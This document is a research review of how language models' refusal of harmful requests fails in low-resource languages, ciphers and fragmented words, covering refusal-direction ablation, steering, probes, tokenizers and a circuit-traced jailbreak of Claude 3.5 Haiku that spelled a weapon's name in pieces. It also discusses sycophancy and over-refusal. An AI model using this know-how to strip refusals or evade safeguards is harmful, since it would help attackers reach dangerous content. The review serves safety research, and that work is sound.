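The correction makes small samples a serious problem. The model refused about 46 of the 572 Tajik prompts (8 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for compliance after ablating the Tajik direction runs from 89.9 to 94.1 percent. That corresponds to a Δ from about −0.26 to 0.26, even if the baseline is treated as exact, so there could be a modest effect when the measured Δ is zero.

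Ablating the Bashkir direction unexpectedly lowered compliance on Bashkir prompts from 87.9 to 72.2 percent, with WildGuard labeling about 90 more responses as refusals. A ceiling effect can't explain a drop this large, because it would only keep compliance from rising. The ablation may have disrupted the answers enough for WildGuard to label some of them refusals, or the direction may have carried something that normally helped the model comply.

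Ivanova concludes that refusal directions vary in how universal they are, because those from English and Belarusian transfer broadly while those from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably affect refusal in any language tested. The claim about Tajik is too strong. Its direction raised compliance from 24.7 to 71.9 percent on Belarusian prompts and from 4.9 to 33.2 percent on English ones, both of which the model usually refused without the intervention. The Tajik direction may well contain part of the shared refusal direction, but Ivanova didn't compare it with random directions, so it might instead have raised compliance by disrupting the model more generally.

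Steering avoids this ceiling because compliance that starts high has room to fall. Adding the English direction cut compliance from 92 to 43 percent in Tajik, from 88 to 41 percent in Bashkir and from 24 to 1 percent in Belarusian. Aziz and colleagues found that prompts in lower-resource languages need more of the direction added before the model refuses, so the higher compliance that remained in Tajik and Bashkir doesn't necessarily mean that the English direction suits those languages less well.

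### Why similar geometry need not mean similar behavior

Two languages can have identical refusal directions even if the model refuses harmful prompts in only one of them. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each activation is two numbers. In English, harmless prompts average (1, 1) and harmful prompts average (3, 1). In another language, harmless prompts average (−1, 4) and harmful prompts average (1, 4). The difference of means is (2, 0) in both languages, so the directions have the same length and a cosine similarity of 1. But if the model refuses whenever the first number exceeds 2, it will refuse typical harmful prompts in English and answer them in the other language. Subtracting the averages removes the shift between languages that caused this failure.

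Low similarity between directions can also be misleading. Ivanova found that the Bashkir and English directions were almost perpendicular at layer 30, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01. Yet ablating the English direction removed about 81 percent of the refusals that the model still gave in Bashkir, so the English direction evidently mattered for them. The Bashkir direction, computed by contrasting harmful and harmless prompts, may have differed because the model answered most of the harmful ones.

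Comparing directions at only one layer can also miss similarities elsewhere in the model. The Bashkir direction resembled the English one most at around layers 35 to 40, later than the layer Ivanova used for ablation, while the Tajik direction did so at around layers 20 to 25. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) may have this limitation, because its main comparison used layer 16. For directly translated prompts, it reports cosine similarities with English between −0.15 and 0.14 in Twi, Hausa and Amharic, but 0.46 for Swahili in Llama. The study didn't intervene on the directions, so we can't tell from these similarities whether the languages share a way of controlling refusal.

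Steering can also hide differences between directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that geometrically distinct refusal directions had nearly the same effect on behavior when the researchers added them at high strength. So if one language's refusal direction also works in another language at high strength, that is weak evidence that the two languages use the same direction.

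The ablations show that refusals in many languages depend on a single direction. A researcher can find it with English prompts alone, and so can an attacker with access to the model's parameters. Languages may still differ in how they activate this direction, since separate features for English and Thai could feed into it. The shared direction also does not protect all languages equally, since Gemma complied with 57 percent of the harmful Yoruba prompts before any ablation.

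### A minimum test for a new language

Before using an English direction to diagnose failures in another language, a researcher should run at least four checks.

1. Measure baseline refusal on harmful and harmless prompts, after a fluent speaker has checked the translations. Report how many harmful prompts the model refused, since only those can show an effect of ablation. If there are only a few dozen, collect more.

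2. Test transfer both ways. Ablate the English direction on prompts in the new language, then ablate the new language's direction on English prompts, where the model has many refusals to lose. If only the English direction transfers, the new one may be a poor estimate, so recompute it at other layers and from more refused prompts before concluding that the mechanisms differ.

3. Steer as well as ablate, and include harmless prompts. Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, used an English direction to raise activations to a minimum projection. At the highest setting in Qwen2.5 7B, refusals of harmful prompts rose by 49 percentage points in Igala and 51 in Hausa. The model also refused 6 percent of harmless prompts in Igala but 50 percent in Hausa, so much of the Hausa gain was indiscriminate. Someone should read the answers too, because many of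 the apparent refusals from the smaller models only expressed uncertainty about the language.

4. Repeat the interventions with random directions. For steering, matching the length isn't enough, because the random directions also need the same search over layers and strengths. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), which used steering to improve accuracy, language vectors beat random ones by only 0.19 to 1.29 points on one benchmark, partly because the search had found settings that suited the random vectors too.

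Ablating a random direction is a weak control because it changes almost nothing. In Qwen2.5 14B's 5,120-number activations, a random direction captures on average 1/5,120 of the squared length. A direction computed after shuffling the harmful and harmless labels is a useful additional control. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used both controls in its steering tests, with three random directions and one from a probe trained on shuffled labels. At one dose, the model kept at least 29 of 30 refusals under these controls.

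Wang and colleagues compared their English refusal direction in Llama with two vectors they call random, which were actually differences of means from other layers or tokens. Ablating one left refusal at 100 percent, while ablating the other cut refusal from 99 to 55 percent but also cut accuracy on a set of science questions from 52.4 to 32.8 percent. Refusal can therefore drop because ablation damages the model, so a transfer test in a new language also needs to measure ordinary abilities in that language.

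## Finding why refusal fails in low-resource languages

Models that refuse harmful requests reliably in English refuse far fewer of them in languages such as Amharic and Swahili, which make up little of their training text. Three studies from 2026 disagree about the cause. Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models still represent the harm in these languages, but that this doesn't lead to refusal. Oppong and colleagues conclude that harmful prompts barely activate the signal that leads to refusal in English. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself degrades.

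The right fix depends on the type of failure. A new threshold and a few dozen examples might be enough to fix an action failure, while fixing a representation failure probably requires more training in the language. All three groups tested Qwen2.5 7B on both Amharic and Swahili, so the choice of model can't explain all of their disagreement.

### A score that shifts and a score that disappears

Aziz and colleagues sorted 23 languages into resource tiers by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. On average, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B refused 87.9 percent of harmful prompts in languages that make up more than 1 percent of the collection, and 78.9 percent in those that make up 0.1 to 1 percent. They refused 43.9 percent in the six languages with smaller shares, which were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. In those six, Gemma refused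 70.3 percent, Llama 32.5 percent and Qwen 28.8 percent.

The researchers then computed a direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in all 23 languages. The AUROC stayed above 0.85 in most languages, but harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages.

A calculation shows how refusal can collapse while the AUROC hardly moves. Suppose that a model refuses every prompt whose harm score exceeds a threshold τ, and that the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If harmful prompts average μ_H and harmless ones μ_N, then

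$$\text{harmful prompts refused} = \Phi(\mu_H - \tau), \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. The share of harmless prompts refused is Φ(μ_N − τ).

| Case | Average scores (harmful, harmless) | Threshold | Harmful refused (%) | Harmless refused (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3, 0 | 1.5 | 93 | 7 | 0.98 |
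| Shifted language | 1.2, −1 | 1.5 | 38 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Shifted language, new threshold | 1.2, −1 | 0.1 | 86 | 14 | 0.94 |
| Language with almost no signal | 0.21, 0 | −0.89 | 86 | 81 | 0.56 |

In the shifted language, refusal of harmful prompts falls from 93 to 38 percent, even though harmful prompts still usually score higher than harmless ones. Most of the drop comes from the shift. If the two averages had only moved closer together around the old threshold, to 2.6 and 0.4, the model would still refuse 86 percent of harmful prompts. Moving the threshold to 0.1 in the shifted language also brings refusal to 86 percent, but the model then refuses 14 percent of harmless prompts.

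No threshold helps much when the AUROC is 0.56. A threshold low enough to make the model refuse 86 percent of harmful prompts also makes it refuse 81 percent of harmless ones, and even the best threshold separates the two refusal rates by only about 9 percentage points. The dispute is largely about which of these two cases describes real low-resource languages.

A pure shift doesn't fit all of Aziz and colleagues' results. It should also make refusals of harmless prompts rarer, but they rose from about 1 percent in high-resource languages to about 10 percent in low-resource ones. Part of the rise may come from scoring errors. GPT-4o-mini labeled the answers, and when people checked 600 from low-resource languages, they found it had marked 32 of the 473 non-refusals as refusals. Yoruba, where refusals of harmless prompts were unusually common, also raises the low-resource average, which is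 6.5 percent without it.

### How much the final token reveals about harm

Aziz and colleagues read activations at the final token of the prompt. In the chat format, this is the last closing token, where Zhao and colleagues found that prompts group mainly by whether the model refuses them. Aziz and colleagues call their direction a harmfulness direction, but removing it also lowers refusal, so it qualifies as a refusal direction. The lower scores may therefore result from the failure to refuse rather than cause it, as with the overlap that Wang and colleagues measured in 14 languages.

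However, refusal can't account for the high AUROCs. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4 percent of harmful prompts and 5.4 percent of harmless ones, so a score that tracked only refusal would not separate them. Something else in the activations separates them. It could be whether the prompt is harmful, but it could also be topic or phrasing, because the harmless prompts came from Alpaca.

Matched prompts provide a better test. For *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra took 385 harmful prompts and replaced the harmful phrases with harmless ones, keeping sentence structure and length. They translated the pairs into 17 other languages and trained a new probe in each. In Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.85 from early layers onward, even though refusal often failed. In Yoruba and Zulu, AUROCs fell close to 0.5 in late layers.

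This supports an action failure in Swahili and a representation failure in the languages with the least training text. The control is incomplete because the two prompts in a pair still differ in their harmful words, and a probe trained on one Swahili prompt can recognize the same word in another. The Yoruba result also seems to conflict with Aziz and colleagues, whose weakest low-resource scores were still far above guessing. However, they measured those scores at layer 10, 15 or 20, depending on the model, and a signal could be readable there but fade in later layers.

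Ifebi and colleagues also compared the harm signal at the user's message with the refusal signal at the closing token in each language. If refusal failed because too little harm signal reached it, languages with a stronger harm signal should also have a stronger refusal signal. The correlation was 0.53 in Qwen, but −0.68 in Llama and −0.79 in Aya Expanse, a multilingual model. The researchers conclude that low-resource prompts cause refusal to fail by "starving" the refusal direction of input, but the negative correlations in Llama and Aya Expanse don't support that account.

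### The missing English signal in four African languages

Oppong and colleagues looked for the English signal in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions and wrote localized versions that sounded more natural. For each language, the researchers computed the difference of means between harmful and safe prompts, then calculated how much of the English difference it retained:

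$$\text{retained component} = \frac{r_{\text{English}}^{\top}\, r_{\text{language}}}{r_{\text{English}}^{\top}\, r_{\text{English}}} \times 100$$

In the threshold example, the difference along the harm score is 2.2 in the shifted language and 3 in English, so the retained component would be 73 percent. The measured values were much smaller. With direct translations, 11 of the 12 combinations of language and model retained less than 10 percent, and six of those had negative values. The exception, Swahili in Llama 3.1 8B, retained 27 percent.

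This is weaker evidence against a simple shift in scores than it appears, because the safe prompts came from a different dataset in English than in the African languages. The Twi prompts, for example, came from a collection of parallel English and Twi text. Each difference therefore mixes harm with the style and topics of a particular dataset. Suppose that an activation holds three numbers, the first for harm and the others for two kinds of style. If the English difference is (1, 3, 0) and the Hausa difference is (1, 0, 3), the retained component is only 10 percent, even though the harm signal is the same in both languages.

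Reusing one set of safe prompts within a language has the opposite effect. The differences for translated and localized prompts both subtract the same safe average, so anything unusual about those safe prompts appears in both differences and makes them more alike. The paper reports cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996 between these differences and treats this as evidence that translated and localized prompts have similar meanings, but some of that similarity could come from the shared safe prompts.

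An English-trained probe gave less uniform results than the retained component. In Mistral 7B, it assigned fairly high harm probabilities to Swahili prompts, although their retained component was −7.4 percent. The Swahili activations evidently resembled those from harmful English prompts in some ways that the difference of means did not capture.

The models' answers may be more informative than the geometry. Native speakers who read them for Oppong and colleagues found repeated phrases, invented Bible verses and replies in the wrong language. When asked a question in Twi, Qwen2.5 replied in French that the question appeared to be in Wolof. It answered an Amharic question in Chinese, and Mistral's Amharic included strings that aren't words. These models failed to understand the request or to write the language, which are more basic problems than failing to recognize harm.

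The paper also cites a Swahili request for help finding a buyer for stolen goods as proof that Mistral understood the language and intent and complied anyway. But according to the annotation beside the example, Mistral failed to understand one version of the request and had limited understanding of the other. So a response that opens by complying is weak evidence of an action failure.

Garbled answers also make refusal rates harder to interpret. Aziz and colleagues had their automated judge count garbled or irrelevant text as a non-refusal unless it clearly refused. That is reasonable for measuring refusal, but Qwen didn't refuse 95.6 percent of harmful Amharic prompts, and some of those answers may have been useless to an attacker.

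### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

Balani and Panda tested whether probes' AUROCs stay high when the harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones. They trained the probes on English activations from Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, then applied them to nine other languages. They paired harmful AdvBench prompts with Alpaca instructions as easy negatives, and used XSTest for the hard negatives.

With easy negatives, Qwen's AUROC was 0.977 in Amharic and at least 0.99 in every other language, much as Aziz and colleagues would predict. With hard negatives, it fell by an average of only 0.017 in Spanish, French and Mandarin, but by an average of 0.276 in Telugu, Swahili and Amharic. In Amharic it fell to 0.561, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.496 to 0.601, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. Aya showed nearly the same pattern, with an AUROC of 0.547 in Amharic.

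For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) made 200 harmful prompts by slightly editing safe ones so that they became clearly unsafe. Balani and Panda describe these harmful prompts as "safe requests deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones". If that were true, both groups of prompts would be harmless and the AUROC would not measure anything about harm. Balani and Panda probably labeled the prompts correctly and described them wrongly, because they report the same numbers of harmful and harmless prompts as XSTest and an English AUROC of 0.997. Anyone relying on the result should still check the labels.

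Other differences between the two tests matter more. The harmful prompts changed along with the harmless ones, from AdvBench instructions to XSTest questions. The layer changed too, because each test used the layer that worked best in English. Qwen's was layer 13 for easy negatives and 23 for hard ones, and Aya's were layers 3 and 20. A probe that works as early as layer 3 of 32 may well be relying on surface cues, which supports the criticism of easy negatives. But some of the drop in low-resource languages could come from English probes transferring less well at later layers. Testing the easy negatives at layer 23 in Qwen would show how much of its drop comes from the change of layer.

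Translation could also have changed the meaning of the prompts. Of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, 25 depend on words with two meanings and another 25 on figures of speech, such as "killing time" at an airport. French and Spanish share that idiom, but in a language without it, a literal translation could be nonsense or refer to actual killing.

Balani and Panda used a small, 600-million-parameter translation model and checked its output by translating it back into English and comparing the characters with the original. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored nearly the same on this check, yet their AUROCs fell by 0.208, 0.039 and 0.019, so general translation quality can't be the whole explanation. The check can't catch idioms translated literally, though, because a word-for-word translation of "kill time" comes back as "kill time".

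The probe's position also makes its results ambiguous. Like Aziz and colleagues, Balani and Panda read the last closing token. In English, the model usually refuses XSTest's unsafe prompts and answers most of its safe ones, so a probe trained on English could learn to predict refusal instead of detecting harm. It would fail in any language where the model rarely refuses, even if the model represented the prompts as harmful. The table compares the AUROCs in Qwen2.5 7B with the refusal rates that Aziz and colleagues measured in the same model.

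| Language | Harmful prompts refused (%) | AUROC, easy negatives | AUROC, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Spanish | 85.7 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| French | 85.1 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Arabic | 82.5 | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Chinese | 81.3 | 0.999 | 0.964 |
| Hindi | 66.3 | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Swahili | 22.9 | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 4.4 | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Refusal rates and AUROCs on hard negatives rank the languages in almost the same order, although they come from different prompts. Balani and Panda's explanation fits this pattern, because a model that represents harm less clearly should refuse less, but a probe that detects refusal rather than harm would also produce it. Measurements at the last user token could distinguish the two explanations, because the harm signal should be stronger there and refusal should matter less, but neither study took them.

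Balani and Panda also never trained a probe in the target language. Their results show that the English probe stops working on hard negatives, but they don't show that the information is gone. In Swahili, the English probe had an AUROC of 0.786, while the Swahili-trained probes in *Minionese* had at least 0.85 on their matched pairs. The prompts differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The most useful next experiment would use prompt pairs written by native speakers of a low-resource language and apply probes trained in that language to activations at the last user token. It should report results separately for harmful prompts that the model answered coherently. High AUROCs on those prompts would be evidence of an action failure. AUROCs near 0.5 at every layer would be evidence of a representation failure, provided the same method worked in English.

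### Using a repair to test the diagnosis

If harm scores are only shifted, recalibrating them should restore refusal. Aziz and colleagues tested this with a method that classifies each prompt as harmful or harmless and steers the model accordingly. They converted the harmfulness directions of the ten high-resource languages into ten perpendicular directions, and the classifier uses the prompt's position along these. Its threshold is set partly on 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. If the classifier labels the prompt harmful, the method adds the high-resource direction to the activations at one layer. Otherwise it ablates that direction.

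The measure was selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, averaged over three models and six low-resource languages. Two earlier steering methods received the same training data.

| Method | Harmful refused (%) | Harmless refused (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 43.9 | 9.9 | 34.0 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6 | 52.8 | 6.8 |
| CAST | 51.9 | 18.3 | 33.6 |
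| Calibrated classifier | 67.2 | 12.7 | 54.5 |

AdaSteer, which adjusts the steering strength for each prompt, made the models refuse more than half of harmless requests. CAST, which steers only when a score crosses a threshold, barely changed selectivity. The calibrated classifier raised selectivity by about 20 points and barely affected accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test, though the models had answered only 23 to 35 percent of those questions correctly beforehand.

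The Llama results show why the threshold matters. Llama's selectivity fell from 26.6 to 19.0 with a classifier trained only on high-resource languages, but adding the 64 examples from the target language raised it to 41.5. Even without those examples, Qwen's selectivity rose from 15.3 to 38.6 and Gemma's from 60.1 to 75.6.

Gemma and Qwen seem to have different reasons for still answering some harmful prompts. For Gemma, the classifier had labeled 94 percent of these prompts harmless, so better classification might fix most of the remaining failures. For Qwen, it had correctly labeled 68 percent of them harmful, and the model answered even after the method added the direction. In Amharic, the most extreme case, the classifier caught 83.6 percent of Qwen's harmful prompts, but 62 percent of those still didn't lead to a refusal. A misplaced classifier threshold can't explain these failures.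 The added vector may have been too short, later layers may not use the direction in Amharic, or the model may be unable to write a recognizable refusal in the language.

The method also worked on IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts that native speakers had written or edited in Indonesian and three regional languages. It raised refusal from 6 to 68 percent in Qwen, from 15 to 89 percent in Gemma and from 16 to 60 percent in Llama. Adding the direction to every prompt raised refusal slightly more, because all of these prompts were harmful and the classifier had no harmless ones to exclude.

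None of these tests used harmless prompts that sound harmful (hard negatives), so the repair doesn't refute Balani and Panda. They argue that a weak signal can still support a useful threshold when the harmless prompts are easy to tell from harmful ones. Under the bell-curve assumptions above, their AUROC of 0.786 for Swahili would limit selectivity on hard negatives to about 42 points at any threshold, and the limit for Amharic would be about 9.

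The evidence so far suggests that refusal fails for different reasons in different languages and models. Gemma usually still refuses in low-resource languages, and recalibration corrects many of its failures, which suggests that it recognizes the harm but fails to act on it. In Amharic, Qwen's understanding, recognition of harm and refusal may all be failing. Swahili falls between these cases. Its harm signal is readable but may be too weak to distinguish a dangerous request from one that only sounds dangerous.

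### Tokens per word as a possible cause

A tokenizer built mostly from text in English and other common languages has few whole words from languages such as Telugu or Amharic, so it splits their words into many tokens. The average number of tokens per word is called fertility. High fertility could plausibly weaken refusal because the model has to combine the tokens of a word before it can recognize the request's topic.

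Balani and Panda measured fertility as the number of tokens in a translation per word of the English original. In Qwen, it ranged from 1.07 for Mandarin to 8.19 for Telugu. Languages with higher fertility tended to lose more AUROC on hard negatives, with a correlation of 0.59 in Qwen (p = 0.09) and 0.72 in Aya (p = 0.03). After they controlled for translation quality and resource tier, the correlations were about 0.55 and neither was statistically significant. Nine languages are too few to separate the effect of fertility from those of translation quality and resource tier, which tend to vary with it.

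Tokens per word also poorly predicts how much AUROC falls in individual languages. In Qwen, Hindi needs slightly more tokens per word than Amharic (5.34 compared with 5.16), but its AUROC fell by only 0.069, while Amharic's fell by 0.416. Telugu needs far more tokens per word than Amharic, but its AUROC fell half as much. Hindi is less of an exception in Aya, whose tokenizer uses 3.93 tokens per word for Hindi and 8.06 for Amharic.

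Hindi helps separate the effects of fragmentation from those of scarce training text. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) compared 111 languages using a tokenizer from the Qwen3 family. Hindi needed more than four times as many tokens as English for the same content, and Odia about ten times as many. A language's script predicted fragmentation better than its resource level did, and many low-resource languages written in the Latin alphabet were much less fragmented than Hindi. Swahili and Yoruba use the Latin alphabet, yet Qwen refuses fewer harmful prompts in them than in Hindi. If they are also less fragmented than Hindi, fragmentation can't be the main reason refusal fails in them.

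*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar relationship for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user regardless of the facts, in a larger study of six models and 38 languages. The researchers gave each model two prewritten replies and recorded which one it assigned a higher probability. Models favored the agreeable reply 11 to 36 percentage points more often in the five languages with the least training data than in high-resource ones. In Qwen2.5 7B, the gap was almost the same for neutral topics (18.2 points) as for safety-critical ones (19.8), which suggests a general loss of ability more than a specific failure of safety training.

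Shah and colleagues call fertility a "structural driver" of these failures, but their evidence is a correlation across languages. They also count tokens between spaces, which inflates the figure for Khmer, Lao and Burmese, three of the five languages with the least data, because these languages don't put spaces between words. Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, showed no extra sycophancy in the low-resource group, but it has both a specialized tokenizer and more training data in those languages, so it is unclear which of the two helped.

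*Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (2026) gives more direct evidence that fragmentation can matter. Splitting safety-related words into pieces weakened a refusal signal in late layers, even though models could still partly interpret the pieces. To test whether fragmentation also explains failures in Amharic or Telugu, Balani and Panda suggest adding whole words from these languages to a model's vocabulary and repeating the measurements. The model would need some further training to use the new tokens, so the experiment should include a second copy trained on the same text with the old tokenizer. If only the copy with the larger vocabulary improved, fragmentation would be the likely cause.

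## Locating the harm signal in encoded and fragmented text

English can be as hard for a model to read as Amharic when the user writes it in a cipher, supplies a word in pieces or breaks words into odd fragments. If a model answers a harmful request written this way, it may have been unable to decode the text. It may have worked out the meaning only while writing its answer, after the point when it usually decides whether to refuse. Or it may have represented the request as harmful before that point and still answered.

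To tell these cases apart, researchers need a behavioral test and two harm scores, one from the end of the user's message and one from the answer. They also need harmless prompts in the same encoding as a baseline for both scores.

| Case | Decoding harmless text in the same format | Harm score at the last user token | Harm score during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't decode the text | Fails | No separation | No separation |
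| It recognizes the harm late | Usually succeeds | Little or no separation | Rises once the model has written out the hidden content |
| It recognizes the harm but doesn't refuse | Succeeds | Harmful prompts score higher | Usually stays high |

The first case is a representation failure, though the model's answer is then usually useless. The second, late recognition, starts as a representation failure and becomes an action failure if the model continues after the harm signal appears. The third is an action failure from the start.

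### Whether the model can decode the text

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, had five commercial models decode text in nine ciphers. The models were given a worked example for each cipher and could reason step by step. Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly decoded 99 percent of harmless texts in the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, but only 1 percent in Bacon's cipher, a simple scheme that is rare in pretraining text and produces about eight times as many tokens. The researchers concluded that models can decode only ciphers that are common in their pretraining data.

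That conclusion may already be out of date for the largest models. In *Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, Gross, Kaya and colleagues asked four models to write 15 common words in ten ciphers without reasoning first. GPT-5 got at least 29 of 30 prompts right in every cipher. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B got none right in seven of the ten, although many of their answers were off by only a character or two. Writing single words in cipher is a different task from reading sentences, so the two studies aren't directly comparable, but investigators clearly have to test the particular model and cipher they are studying.

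A weak model can look safe if no one checks whether it can decode the requests. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) excluded Llama 3.1 8B from a test with requests in Base64, a common text encoding, because the model couldn't decode them. Its low rate of harmful answers on that test would not have been evidence about its safety training.

The test should use harmless text, because a model may refuse to decode harmful text that it can read. For harmful instructions in the Caesar cipher, Claude's rate of exact matches fell from 99 to 64 percent, and the average similarity of its output to the correct text, measured by character edits, fell from 1.00 to 0.70. The two measures fell by similar amounts, as they would if Claude decoded most instructions perfectly and refused the rest. In Atbash, which reverses the alphabet, exact matches fell from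 90 to 58 percent but similarity fell only from 0.99 to 0.92, so most of the misses must have been small errors. Maskey and colleagues' summary measure treats both drops as over-refusal, which is probably wrong for Atbash.

A model that passes the test may still recognize the harm late. It may be able to decode the text when it has room to write out the steps, but not have decoded it by the end of the user's message, where the decision to refuse normally begins.

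### A word recognized only after the model wrote it

The most detailed evidence of late recognition comes from a single prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. Their graphs drew on 30 million sparse features.

When a user asked in plain words how to make a certain weapon, features for the weapon combined with the word "make" to activate features for making that weapon. These activated features for harmful requests, which led to a refusal. The researchers then studied a prompt that contained the weapon's name in pieces and an instruction to put them together. Haiku wrote the name, gave some information about making the weapon, and refused only in its second sentence.

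The graph indicated that Haiku had not worked out the word before writing it, although a reader of the answer would assume it had. Separate groups of features each raised the probability of part of the word, but the model never combined them into a representation of the weapon. At the last tokens before the answer, two features related to harmful requests or refusals reached only about 2 percent of their level on the plain request, while a less specific refusal feature reached 30 percent. Someone who measured harm only at those tokens would have found a representation failure.

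The model did not refuse as soon as it wrote the word. At that point, the two most relevant harm features reached about 30 and 10 percent of their highest level on the plain request. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the model had represented the weapon but had not connected it with the request to make one. To test this, they intervened on the model's features at that token. Activating a feature for making the weapon could cause an immediate refusal, but activating features for the weapon in general, across a range of strengths, never raised the probability of one above 6 percent.

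The comparison supports their explanation because both interventions concerned the same weapon, but only one included the idea of making it. However, they had to activate the feature at ten times the level it reached later in the answer, and strong steering can cause refusals that a model would not normally produce.

Haiku made the missing connection when it restated the request at the start of its answer. Features for making the weapon then rose to roughly 80 percent of their level on the plain request, but the probability of refusing was only about 5 percent. A little later, about 30 percent of continuations still avoided giving details, but once the model had begun a list, it nearly always continued to the end of the clause or sentence. From the restatement onward, this was an action failure, because the model represented the harmful request but was more likely to complete the sentence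 than to break it off.

At the start of the next sentence, features for harmful requests combined with features for new sentences to produce "However", followed by a refusal. To test the role of the new-sentence features, the researchers set them to zero. The model then refused directly, usually without "However", if its attention patterns were held fixed, but continued to comply if they were allowed to change. The timing therefore depends partly on attention, which the graph doesn't explain.

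The team got a satisfying explanation from these graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the paper presents the successful cases. The example shows that a model can produce a harmful word before representing it as a whole. It is unknown how often this explains successful jailbreaks.

### A refusal that did not depend on the request

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2025) followed up by tracing a failed attempt, in which the prompt supplied the same word in pieces but more transparently. Haiku assembled the word internally before answering and refused immediately. The obvious interpretation is that recognizing the word earlier let the normal refusal mechanism work. Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

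The graph didn't support that interpretation either, because it contained no features specifically for making the weapon. Features for the weapon led straight to features for harmful requests, and the word "make" had little influence. Haiku should therefore still refuse if "make" were replaced with a harmless verb. When the team changed the request to one about detecting the weapon, Haiku did refuse, incorrectly implying that the user had asked how to create it. It answered the same harmless question when it was in plain words, and when the weapon's name was split up as in the partly successful jailbreak.

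The model's refusal of the harmful prompt was therefore not evidence that it had understood what the user wanted. In a test that included only harmful encoded requests, the refusal would have counted as a success.

Grammar also affected this case, in the opposite direction. Once Haiku had begun a sentence with a refusal, the sentence had to say what was being refused, and Haiku completed it with making the weapon. When the team suppressed the refusal features, Haiku completed the sentence with an accurate description of the harmless request. The correct information had apparently been available, but the opening words made a different continuation more likely.

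The team couldn't find out why the model refused. Most of the input to the earliest harmful-request features came from the part of the computation that the sparse features fail to reproduce. The researchers suggest that the spelling may have resembled jailbreaks the model had learned to refuse in training, but they found no direct evidence of this. They also found that the text samples they had published for some features were misleading. One feature seemed to concern making the weapon because its samples were too narrow to show that it also responded to usernames and emoji.

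### How ciphers appear in activations

Ciphers raise a similar question about whether a model works with the plain word internally or converts characters without ever representing the meaning. Gross and colleagues examined this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion step to an earlier layer's activations to show which token the model would favor if it stopped there.

When Llama 3.1 8B wrote a common word in Leetspeak, which replaces some letters with digits, the plain English word appeared around layers 22 to 24 of 32. The model began breaking the word into parts at layer 28 and produced the altered characters only in the last two layers. Qwen 3 8B followed the same order, with the plain word appearing at layer 32 of 36. When the models translated from a cipher into English, the lens showed the whole English word as one token instead of a sequence of letters.

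Gemma 2 9B was an exception in Base64. The logit lens showed no English word in its middle layers, and the model went directly to the first encoded characters. This resembles how Haiku assembled a word from parts, although the logit lens can miss information that isn't in the form of an output token. A correct answer in a cipher is therefore weak evidence that the model represented the word's meaning while producing it.

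The study used only 15 harmless words and applied the lens to a few prompts that the models had answered correctly. It didn't measure harm. At most, it shows that the plain meaning can be present before the encoded text appears. A ciphered request from a user is a different test, because the meaning has to be available by the end of the message.

Gross and colleagues also found a connection between ciphers and languages with little training text. They computed a steering vector from pairs of English text and the same text in ROT13, a Caesar cipher. Adding this vector to Llama 3.1 8B's activations sometimes made the model answer in languages such as Swahili, Welsh and Somali. In a map of average activations for 16 languages and ten ciphers, the ciphers formed a cluster, with Amharic and some Indigenous languages nearby.

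They interpret this as a sign that the model represents ciphers partly as it does languages. But rare languages and ciphers may be close together only because Llama processes both poorly. The steering results don't show which explanation is right, because a vector that pushes activations away from ordinary English could produce many kinds of unusual text. A random vector of the same length would have been a useful control. It is too early to conclude from the map that refusal fails in ciphers for the same reason as in Amharic.

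### Why studies of probes on ciphers disagree

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) found that a probe trained to detect harm in plain text missed much of the harm in ciphered text. If the models decoded ciphers into the same internal representation of harm that they use for plain text, the probe should have worked on both. It was a linear probe trained on the last token's activation at layer 32 in copies of Llama 3.1 70B, some fine-tuned to handle particular ciphers and others for ordinary purposes. Adding a single family of ciphers to the probe's training data raised its accuracy sharply, and adding more families raised it further.

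The final probe was 96.8 percent accurate on a known type of cipher with a new key and 99.5 percent accurate on a new cipher family, though the new family resembles two of the training ciphers in that it also replaces individual letters. A commercial moderation tool that analyzes only the text caught almost none of the ciphered prompts.

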